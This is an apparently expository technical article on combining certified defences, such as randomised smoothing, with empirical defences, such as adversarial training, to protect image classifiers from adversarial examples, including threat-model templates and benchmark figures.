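# Combining certified and empirical defences against adversarial inputs in deployed systems

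## Adversarial inputs and the two kinds of defence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Its best-known branch concerns evasion, in which the attacker makes a trained model give a wrong answer by altering the input rather than the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, traces evasion back to 1988 and dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for the altered input in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Using changes that a person can hardly see, they could make neural networks mislabel every image they tried.

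Defences against adversarial inputs are either empirical or certified. Engineers train an empirical defence to withstand known attacks, then measure its strength by attacking it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer.

### A panda and a gibbon

The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. For each pixel value they computed the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error changes as that value increases. Then they moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error. On GoogLeNet's number scale, 0.007 is the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person,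 but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*).

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of *n* input values by a weight and adding up the results, and suppose the weights have average size *m*. An attacker who moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the score by ε*mn*. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, so the small shifts add up to a large one. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its positive and negative shifts mostly cancel. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, noise so heavy that people could barely read the digits still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial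 changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A model that copes well with noisy images may therefore still have no resistance to an attacker.

### Perturbation sets, norms and attackers

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) points out that a wrong answer on an altered image would be trivial if the image no longer resembled the original, so only small changes are interesting. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The threat model fixes a perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of an input that the attacker may use. This set is usually a ball of radius ε around the original, and its shape depends on how one measures the size of a change.

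Two measures of the size of a change, or norms, dominate the literature. The l-infinity norm is the largest shift in any single value. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used test set of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, giving 3,072 values, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. A common l-infinity limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker who shifts every value by the full amount makes a change of l2 length 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74. An attacker who instead turns a single value from 0 to 1 makes a change of l2 length 1, which is well inside an l2 ball of radius 1.74 but about thirty times the l-infinity limit. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with its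 norm and radius.

(Plenty of realistic changes fit neither kind of ball. A slight rotation moves almost every pixel value, and Anderson and colleagues show a stop sign with stickers on it, where the change is in plain view and still does not confuse a human driver.)

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Black-box attackers cannot compute the gradient directly, but secrecy gives a model only limited protection. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also compute an adversarial example on their own model and use it on the target, which is called a transfer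 attack. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples often carried over even between networks trained on entirely different images. Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attackers, since a defence that withstands the worst case should withstand milder ones.

### What an attack shows and what a certificate shows

The leading empirical defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked versions of its own training images. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of it on handwritten digits, the error rate under their one-step gradient attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This was a large gain, but it was measured against only one attack. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recount that after defenders trained against one-step attacks, attackers moved on to attacks with many steps. A good result for an empirical defence means that no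 attack tried so far has worked on the inputs tested. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, state that an attacker needs only one way through a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none.

A certificate addresses the defender's side of that asymmetry. In the definition of Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a classifier *F* is locally robust at an input *x* if

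$$\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x')=F(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

A certifier is a procedure that tries to prove this for a given input. It is sound if it never issues a certificate when the statement is false. The proof does not depend on any particular attack, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, whereas one more successful attack does not refute an empirical score of 60%, because the score already allows for failures.

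An input without a certificate may still be robust, because the certifier may have failed to find a proof. Deciding exactly whether an input is robust is NP-complete for neural networks and too slow in practice for large ones, so most usable certifiers fail to certify some robust inputs. Even when a certifier does issue a certificate, it may hold only at a stated confidence. The main example is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. Mangal and colleagues give 99.9% as the usual minimum confidence for a public leaderboard.

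People also tend to read too much into a certificate. It says that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. A classifier that returned the same label for every input would earn a certificate everywhere and be useless, which is roughly the example that Cullen and colleagues use. Nor does a certificate show that the input is clean. Suppose an attacker makes a large change and lands deep in the territory of the wrong label. The system may then certify the wrong answer, and the certificate will be perfectly valid. (An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot do this. If the answer is constant over the ball around the altered image, and the original lies in that ball, then the two images have the same label and the attack has achieved nothing.)

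### The ordering of the three accuracies

The quantity one would like to know is true robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation set. Nobody can usually compute it. Attacks and certificates trap it from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose classification has been proven stable. Accuracy under attack is the share that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

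| Images | Answer on the clean image | Strongest attack tried | Certificate | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | right | fails | yes | yes |
| 18 | right | fails | no | unknown |
| 30 | right | succeeds | no | no |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | does not count | no |

Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 60% and certified accuracy is 42%. True robust accuracy is therefore between 42% and 60%, and the 18 undecided images account for the gap. If a better attack breaks 7 of them, the upper limit drops to 53%. If a sharper certifier then proves 5 of the rest robust, the lower limit rises to 47%. No attack within the set can break a certified image, provided that the certifier is sound.

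The ordering holds within the test set without further assumptions. To extend the lower limit to unseen images, Mangal and colleagues assume that images with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within ε of a natural image. The extension must also allow for sampling error. With 100 images, one standard error is about five percentage points.

The ordering holds only when both figures describe the same model, the same test images and the same perturbation set, and published figures often do not. For example, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports certificates in the l2 norm but attacks in the l-infinity norm. Both results may be useful, but the difference between them is not meaningful. A similar problem arises with randomised smoothing. Its certificate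 covers the majority vote, so an attack on the underlying network alone gives no upper limit on the certified system's robust accuracy.

### Gradient masking

The reliability of accuracy measured under attack depends on the strength of the attack. A defence masks gradients when it hides or distorts the gradients that attacks follow, so that the search fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. This raises measured accuracy without improving true robust accuracy.

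Many early defences failed because they relied on gradient masking, and an attacker who approximates the missing gradient, or does without it, can still find adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

One of the two defences that did not rely on masking was a version of adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 0.031. Masking is still a problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image before classifying it, to remove the attacker's changes. One of the compression models, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that substituted an approximate gradient.

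### Why combine the two

Empirical defences keep more accuracy than certified ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports that they achieved the best robustness at the time but offer no guarantees. Dhar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures for plain randomised smoothing show how much accuracy is lost with certification. An undefended network classifies about 95% of these images correctly. The table below shows certified accuracy at two noise levels, and the radius 0 column gives accuracy with no attacker.

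| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.3% | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 41.3% | 23.2% | 9.3% | 0% |

These radii are small. An l2 radius of 0.5, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, changes each by little more than two brightness steps out of 255. An l2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the whole l-infinity set of 8/255, and at that radius smoothing at these noise levels proves almost nothing. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy against the attacks tried on essentially that set. Certifiers designed for the l-infinity norm suit it better than smoothing does. Cullen and colleagues add that certified regions are often too small to rule out changes a person could not see.

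An empirical defence may fail against a new attack. A certificate cannot fail within the set of changes it covers, but it guarantees nothing outside that set, and it lowers the system's accuracy on all inputs, attacked or not. A combined system is intended to provide a proven minimum of robustness to small changes and well-tested but unproven resistance to larger ones.

Proposals for such systems usually call for certificates, empirical defences that do not depend on gradient masking, and ensembles, which merge the answers of several models because an input that fools one may not fool the rest. Actual designs do not always follow these recommendations. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train each network of an ensemble with a different level of random noise, add noise again when the system is running, merge the answers by a vote and certify the result with an extended form of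 randomised smoothing. They add the noise partly to obscure the gradients, but acknowledge that such defences create a false sense of security and say they added a certificate for this reason. The certificate solves the problem within the certified radius, because a sound proof does not depend on what an attacker can see. Beyond that radius, the only evidence of robustness comes from testing the system with attacks, and obscured gradients make the system look more robust in those tests than it is.

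## Stating the attacker and the requirement

Nobody can test a defence without knowing which attacker it is meant to stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. An engineer also has to estimate how much harm a failure would cause and decide what the system may do when its prediction is uncertain.

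Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find in *Lost in Vagueness* that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but underspecifies both what robustness means and how to assess it. CEN-CENELEC's draft security standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), proceeds from a system's circumstances to its vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then to measures and tests. It includes clauses on the attacker's knowledge and on acceptance criteria. The draft was open for public comment until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

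### From a hazard to a threat model

On a hypothetical marketplace website, sellers upload photographs and a classifier refuses pictures of banned weapons. The hazard is that a weapon goes on sale. The attacker benefits only when the classifier accepts a weapon photo, so a test that counts every change of label would measure the wrong thing. The attacker may not even need that error. A seller could upload a picture of a closed box and name the weapon in the text, and no image defence would help. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) warn in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an easier route to the same goal is a sign that the adversarial-example problem may be the wrong one to study.

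The next decision is where the attacker can enter the system. Someone who uploads a digital file can set every pixel value exactly. Someone who can only change the scene in front of a camera has to make a change, such as a sticker on a road sign, that still works as distance, angle and light vary. An attacker on the sensor signal might shine a laser into the lens or tamper with the data between camera and model. A test built for one of these entry points may provide little evidence about the others. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists 50 classic attacks and marks only two as workable on physical objects.

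*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work on AI systems. White-box evasion by an outsider was possible in 4.1% of cases and black-box evasion in 34.6%. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries and about 16% allowed unlimited queries. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven black-box attacks in the paper's comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice.

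Carlini and colleagues nevertheless advise assuming that the attacker knows the whole defence, apart from small secrets that the defender can replace and the attacker cannot extract, such as fresh random numbers. That advice seems right for testing, even where real attackers have limited access. In the same survey, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune models made by third parties. An attacker may be able to download the same base model and use it to compute a transfer attack without querying the deployed system.

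What the system returns is separate from what the attacker knows about the system. *SoK* (2026), which covers privacy attacks, distinguishes them because a service that explains its decisions can reveal gradients while its parameters stay secret. Certified radii can also leak information. Cullen and colleagues argue that only trusted users should see them, since an attacker can use a radius to work out where to search.

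The template below puts these decisions together. All the figures in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Field | What to state | Marketplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What goes wrong, and for whom | A banned weapon goes on sale |
| Goal | Which errors help the attacker | A weapon photo is accepted |
| Entry point | Digital file, camera scene or sensor signal | Digital file |
| Limits | What the altered input must preserve | Buyers can still recognise the weapon |
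| Knowledge | Model, training data, defence | Everything except fresh random numbers |
| Output | Label, scores, explanation, radius | "Accepted" or "refused" only |
| Queries | Number, and what enforces the limit | 50 a day per account, ten accounts |
| Cost of failure | Harm, and how soon someone can undo it | Listing stays up until a user reports it |
| Abstention | Whether allowed, and who takes over | Allowed; staff can review 5% of uploads |
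| Exclusions | Attacks that other controls must handle | Tampering with training data |

The last row matters if the marketplace retrains its model on user uploads. Sellers would then control part of the training data, which NIST lists as a separate capability from controlling inputs at run time.

### Choosing the perturbation set

The "limits" row has to become a set of images that a program can search. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of attackers, from one who must make changes that no human could detect to one who may submit anything at all. An attacker between these extremes may change an image visibly as long as its content survives. For example, someone pirating a boxing match can crop the stream or re-film a television screen because the viewers don't mind. The marketplace seller is much the same, and a small ball around the original photo describes neither attacker well.

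| Set | Changes it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| l2 ball | A limited total change, spread out or concentrated | Strong stickers; most shifts of the whole image |
| l-infinity ball | A faint change to every value | A strong change to even one pixel |
| Patch | Any change inside a region of limited size | Faint changes outside that region |
| Rotation | Turning the image by up to a stated angle | Noise, stickers, changes of light |
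| Lighting | A stated range of brightness and contrast | Shadows and glare, unless modelled |

These sets are far apart. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, raising every value by 0.1 is a brightness change any photographer might make. It has an l-infinity size of 25.5/255, about three times the common limit of 8/255, and an l2 length of 38.8. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of the image and can have an l2 length of up to 87. Certified l2 radii are typically around 0.5 or 1.

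The certificate and the empirical test may have to cover different sets of changes, because the certificate can only cover changes for which somebody has a workable proof, while the test should cover the changes that the hazard makes likely. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attackers match real threats poorly, but they defend the norms as a minimum, arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. On that view, a norm certificate is worth having but does not replace a test with rotations, lighting and stickers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, points out that attack success rates under different threat models or objectives are not directly comparable, so the results of those tests need separate entries.

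### Converting a radius between norms

Suppose a certificate guarantees a constant answer for every change δ of l2 length up to *r*, and the requirement is in the l-infinity norm. With *d* input values, no squared shift exceeds the largest one, so

$$\|\delta\|_2^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2\;\le\; d\,\|\delta\|_\infty^2 ,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

If no value shifts by more than *r*/√*d*, the change has l2 length at most *r* and the certificate applies. The guaranteed l-infinity radius is therefore *r*/√*d*. The l2 radius alone cannot guarantee a larger one, because shifting every value by exactly *r*/√*d* already gives a change of length *r*.

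| Image | Values *d* | √*d* | l-infinity radius from l2 radius 0.5 | l2 radius needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 388 | 0.33/255 | 12.2 |

A radius of 0.33/255 is less than one brightness step, so if the model reads an ordinary 8-bit file at its original size, the guaranteed l-infinity ball contains only the original image. The l2 certificate covers more images, such as those that differ from the original by one step in any 16,000 or so of the 150,528 values.

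*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that changing the kind of noise cannot improve how the l-infinity radius depends on *d*, if the noise added to each value is independent, identically distributed, symmetric and continuous. The proof considers a classifier that uses only the sum of all the values. An attacker who moves each value by ε moves the sum by ε*d*, but noise of standard deviation σ on each value gives the sum a standard deviation of only σ√*d*. The attacker's effect relative to the noise therefore grows as √*d*, and σ must grow at the same rate to keep the l-infinity radius constant.

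*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts one reply, that larger images tolerate more noise, which is partly true. If someone enlarges a 32-pixel picture sevenfold to 224 pixels, averaging each block of 49 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of seven, which exactly offsets the sevenfold increase in √*d*. But averaging destroys any fine detail the task depends on. Conversion is still a reasonable method, since *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits converted l2 guarantees with state-of-the-art certified l-infinity robustness.

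### When the certificate is in l2 and the attack in l-infinity

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under an l-infinity transfer attack with certified accuracy at an l2 radius of the same numerical value. Accuracy under attack is higher in every row, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper rightly calls this a consistency check, not a proof that the certificate covers the attack.

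The comparison is weak even as a check. An l-infinity ball of radius ε contains the l2 ball of radius ε and much more, so accuracy under attack below the certified accuracy would not have refuted the certificate. Higher accuracy could mean only that the transfer attack was weak. The paper notes that the two columns also have different denominators, because the attack figure counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model has 90% clean accuracy and keeps 80% of those correct answers under attack, it classifies 72% of all inputs correctly under attack.

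A system that is certified in l2 but must also resist l-infinity perturbations needs testing with attacks in both norms. Attacks in l2 at the certified radius check the certificate, because any success on a certified input reveals a fault in the proof or the code, or a rare sampling error. Attacks in l-infinity at the required radius give an upper limit on robust accuracy in that norm, and the converted l2 certificate gives whatever lower limit there is. For the 32-pixel image, an l2 radius of 0.5 proves robustness up to an l-infinity radius of 2.3/255, and the only evidence between there and 8/255 comes from attacks. For the 224-pixel image, nearly all the l-infinity evidence comes from attacks.

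### Covering several norms at once

A model can instead be trained for more than one norm. The task is a real one only if neither ball contains the other, which for l2 and l-infinity means

$$\sqrt d\,\epsilon_\infty>\epsilon_2>\epsilon_\infty .$$

On 32×32 colour images, neither the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 nor the l2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the other, since 1.74 > 0.5 > 0.031. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, trained the first networks with useful guarantees in every l_p norm with p ≥ 1. Their training controls only the l-infinity norm and the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute shifts. Wherever the network is linear, a guarantee on both balls extends to their convex hull. With an l1 radius of 1 and an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the hull contains an l2 ball of radius 0.18, while the union of the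 two balls contains one of only 0.036. They therefore train the network to have wide linear regions.

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured what happens without such training. Their method, CURE, finds a damaging change in each norm, uses interval bound propagation to bound the network's outputs on a small box around it, and trains on the worse result. It also pulls the safety margins in the two norms towards each other on images that the model already certifies. These are their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

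| Training | Clean | Certified, l-infinity 8/255 | Certified, l2 0.5 | Certified, l1 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| l2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE, fine-tuned from l-infinity | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

(A zero here means that the certifier could not prove any image robust, not that an attack would break every image.) CURE increases the share of images certified in all three norms about eightfold, and part of the benefit carries over to changes it was not trained on. Certified accuracy against a 2 by 2 pixel patch rose from 0% to 16%. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, it was 34.2%, compared with 27.8% for l-infinity training, although plain l2 training did better at 36.6%. But the resulting model misclassifies at least half of its clean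 images, which no marketplace would accept.

Randomised smoothing is another partial answer, although Jiang and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for real-world use. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* runs it twice, with Gaussian noise for l2 and uniform noise for l1, and abstains if the two votes disagree. In one configuration, the average certified l1 radius rose from 0.742 to 0.783 with no loss in l2. An attacker may still be able to force an abstention by changing the label that one vote returns, which matters if abstentions cause serious problems.

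None of these certificates covers an attacker who combines changes, such as a small rotation followed by faint noise. Systems with several kinds of input have the same gap. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) shows that separate certificates for each kind of input do not cover the joint worst case, and derives a certificate for discrete and continuous changes made together.

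### Measurable targets

The rules for abstention and certification have to be set together. Suppose the marketplace accepted a photo automatically only if it had a certificate at l2 radius 0.5. If its model certified about as many images as plain smoothing did on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy was 43.4%, roughly half of all honest uploads would go to staff who can handle only 5%. An attacker could also overwhelm those staff with photos the model can't decide on. The marketplace therefore has to use certification to measure the model's robustness before release, and cannot require a certificate for every photo it accepts.

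Latency limits the choice as well. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that a smoothing certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image. At one millisecond each, 10,000 runs take ten seconds unless they run in parallel. Repeated queries also weaken the stated confidence. If each new draw of noise carries a 0.1% risk of a wrong answer, an attacker who resubmits the same image 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

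Clean accuracy comes first in the list because a defender can usually buy robustness with it, so comparisons between defences are fair only at equal clean accuracy. For the marketplace, again with illustrative figures, the requirement might read:

- **Clean accuracy:** at least 95%, measured separately on honest photos and weapon photos.
- **Accuracy under attack:** the system refuses at least 80% of weapon photos or sends them to staff. The attacker knows the defence. Report one figure each for l2 radius 0.5, l-infinity 4/255, rotation up to 10 degrees, brightness shifts up to 0.1, and stickers covering up to 5% of the image.
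- **Certified accuracy:** at least 50% of weapon photos provably refused at l2 radius 0.5, with 99.9% confidence for each certificate.
- **Abstention rate:** at most 5% of honest photos, with a separate figure for the rate under attack.
- **Latency:** a decision within two seconds for 99% of uploads, on the hardware that the marketplace will actually use.

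## Choosing the component defences

The marketplace requires both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, and no single component is good at both. Adversarial training gives the best accuracy under attack. Randomised smoothing, bound propagation and Lipschitz networks can all provide certificates, and the choice among them depends mostly on the norm, the size of the network and the time available per image.

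### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ until its average loss is small, where the loss *L* measures how wrong the output is on an image *x* with label *y*. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst altered version of each image instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here *S* is the perturbation set, such as all changes of l-infinity size up to 8/255. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps on CIFAR-10:

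1. Start from a random change inside the set.
2. Run the network forward on the altered image and then backward, to find how the loss changes with each input value.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the weights using the attacked image and its original label.

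Suppose one value has brightness 100 out of 255, the random start puts it at 103, and the loss rises with brightness. The next two steps take it to 105 and 107, and the third would take it to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. A value that starts at the bottom of the allowed range, at 92, needs eight steps to reach 108, so ten steps are two more than it needs to cross the whole range.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration of adversarial training takes nine times the normal compute. A rough count gives a similar figure. If a forward pass, a backward pass to the inputs, and the gradients for the weights each take one unit of compute, a normal iteration takes three units. Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the inputs, take 20 units, and an update on both the clean and the attacked image takes six. The total is 26 units, or about 8.7 times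 the normal amount. The deployed model is an ordinary network, so predictions take no extra compute.

In published work, adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as normal training, according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They reduce this by training mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In one comparison, halving the width and height of the images in the long first stage cut that stage's computation by 75%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points and accuracy under attack by 2.0.

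Most recent recipes use a variant called TRADES, which adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty, weighted by β, for any difference between the clean and attacked outputs. Wu, Song and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% in one of their models. Accuracy under attack peaked at β = 3 and then fell slightly, so giving up clean accuracy doesn't always improve accuracy under attack.

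Adversarial training also has its own form of overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on unseen images typically peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). Engineers can keep the intermediate version of the network that performs best on held-out images, or train on more data. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on different mixtures of real and computer-generated CIFAR-10 images. With real images only, it reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step attack. With nine generated images for every real one, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%.

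Adversarial training doesn't depend on gradient masking because it adds nothing to the network that would hide the gradients. An attacker can compute exactly the same gradient that the defender used in training. Masking can still occur if the inner attack is too weak. A network trained only on one-step attacks may learn to distort its loss surface close to the training images, so that a single step goes in the wrong direction but a longer attack still succeeds. Any adversarially trained model therefore needs testing with more attack steps than its training used, and with at least one attack that uses no gradients.

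PGD may also miss the worst change in the set, so even a very small training loss is no certificate.

### Leading figures on RobustBench

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, maintains the standard leaderboard for empirical defences. It tests each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD and one that doesn't use gradients. To enter, a model must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies. These rules exclude most designs that have relied on gradient masking. The newest entries in the tables below date from 2024.

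| Test set and limit | Leading entry | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L transformer, December 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Undefended networks in the same tables score 0.00% under attack in all three settings.

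Two published results are higher than the table's. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 in the l-infinity setting in 2025, with 95.76% clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues had already reached 71.0% on ImageNet, 11 points above the leaderboard's best, by training a network with a billion parameters on a billion images. Scale has helped more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model leads the l-infinity table, fitted curves to many training runs and predict that CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. People did no better in a small test, because roughly one in ten attacked images no longer looked like its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time.

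A leaderboard figure can also fall after publication. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% for the leading CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse, an add-on meant to make a finished model more robust. RobustBench's page gives that version 73.10%, which is lower than the network's score without the add-on. An adaptive attack probably lowered the figure, since Croce and colleagues welcome outside attacks that reduce a score and want to show the best-known figure. Someone choosing a mid-table model should check for such corrections before relying on a lead of a point or two.

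The loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. The leading CIFAR-10 model is 1.1 points below RobustBench's undefended network, but 5.8 points below the best undefended result of 99.5%. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 in the l-infinity setting, 3.5 in the l2 setting and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the architecture matches were approximate, though all the ImageNet matches were exact.

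Robustness to an attacker doesn't carry over to every natural disturbance either. Croce and colleagues ran four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across all the kinds of corruption in that test set, but the average is a poor guide for a camera system that will often operate in fog.

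### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier *f* into one with a certificate. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the label that *f* would give most often if one added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let *p*A be the probability of the most common label and *p*B that of the runner-up. The answer of *g* cannot change within an l2 distance of

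$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. An attacker who changes the image by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*. The worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to this movement. Write *a* for Φ⁻¹(*p*A) and *b* for Φ⁻¹(*p*B). For this classifier, the top label's probability falls from Φ(*a*) to Φ(*a* − *r*/σ), and the runner-up's rises from Φ(*b*) to Φ(*b* + *r*/σ). These are equal when *a* − *r*/σ = *b* + *r*/σ, and solving for *r* gives the formula. Every other classifier with the same two probabilities does at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's internals.

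Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a real network, so both prediction and certification rely on sampling.

To make a prediction, the system classifies, say, 1,000 noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two leading labels. It then checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. With an allowed error probability of 0.001, the system returns the leading label if the vote is 560 to 440 but abstains if it is 540 to 460.

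To certify a prediction, the system first classifies a small batch of noisy copies of the input, perhaps 100, to pick a candidate label. It then classifies a fresh batch of 100,000, because reusing the first batch would tend to overstate the candidate's probability, *p*A. It counts the candidate's votes in the second batch and computes a lower confidence limit for *p*A. If the limit is above one half, the runner-up can have at most the remaining probability, and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(*p*A), with the limit used for *p*A. Otherwise the system abstains.

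These are the results for σ = 0.25, 100,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001:

| Votes for the candidate | Lower limit for *p*A | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 80,000 | 0.796 | 0.21 |
| 50,400 | 0.499 | None; the system abstains |

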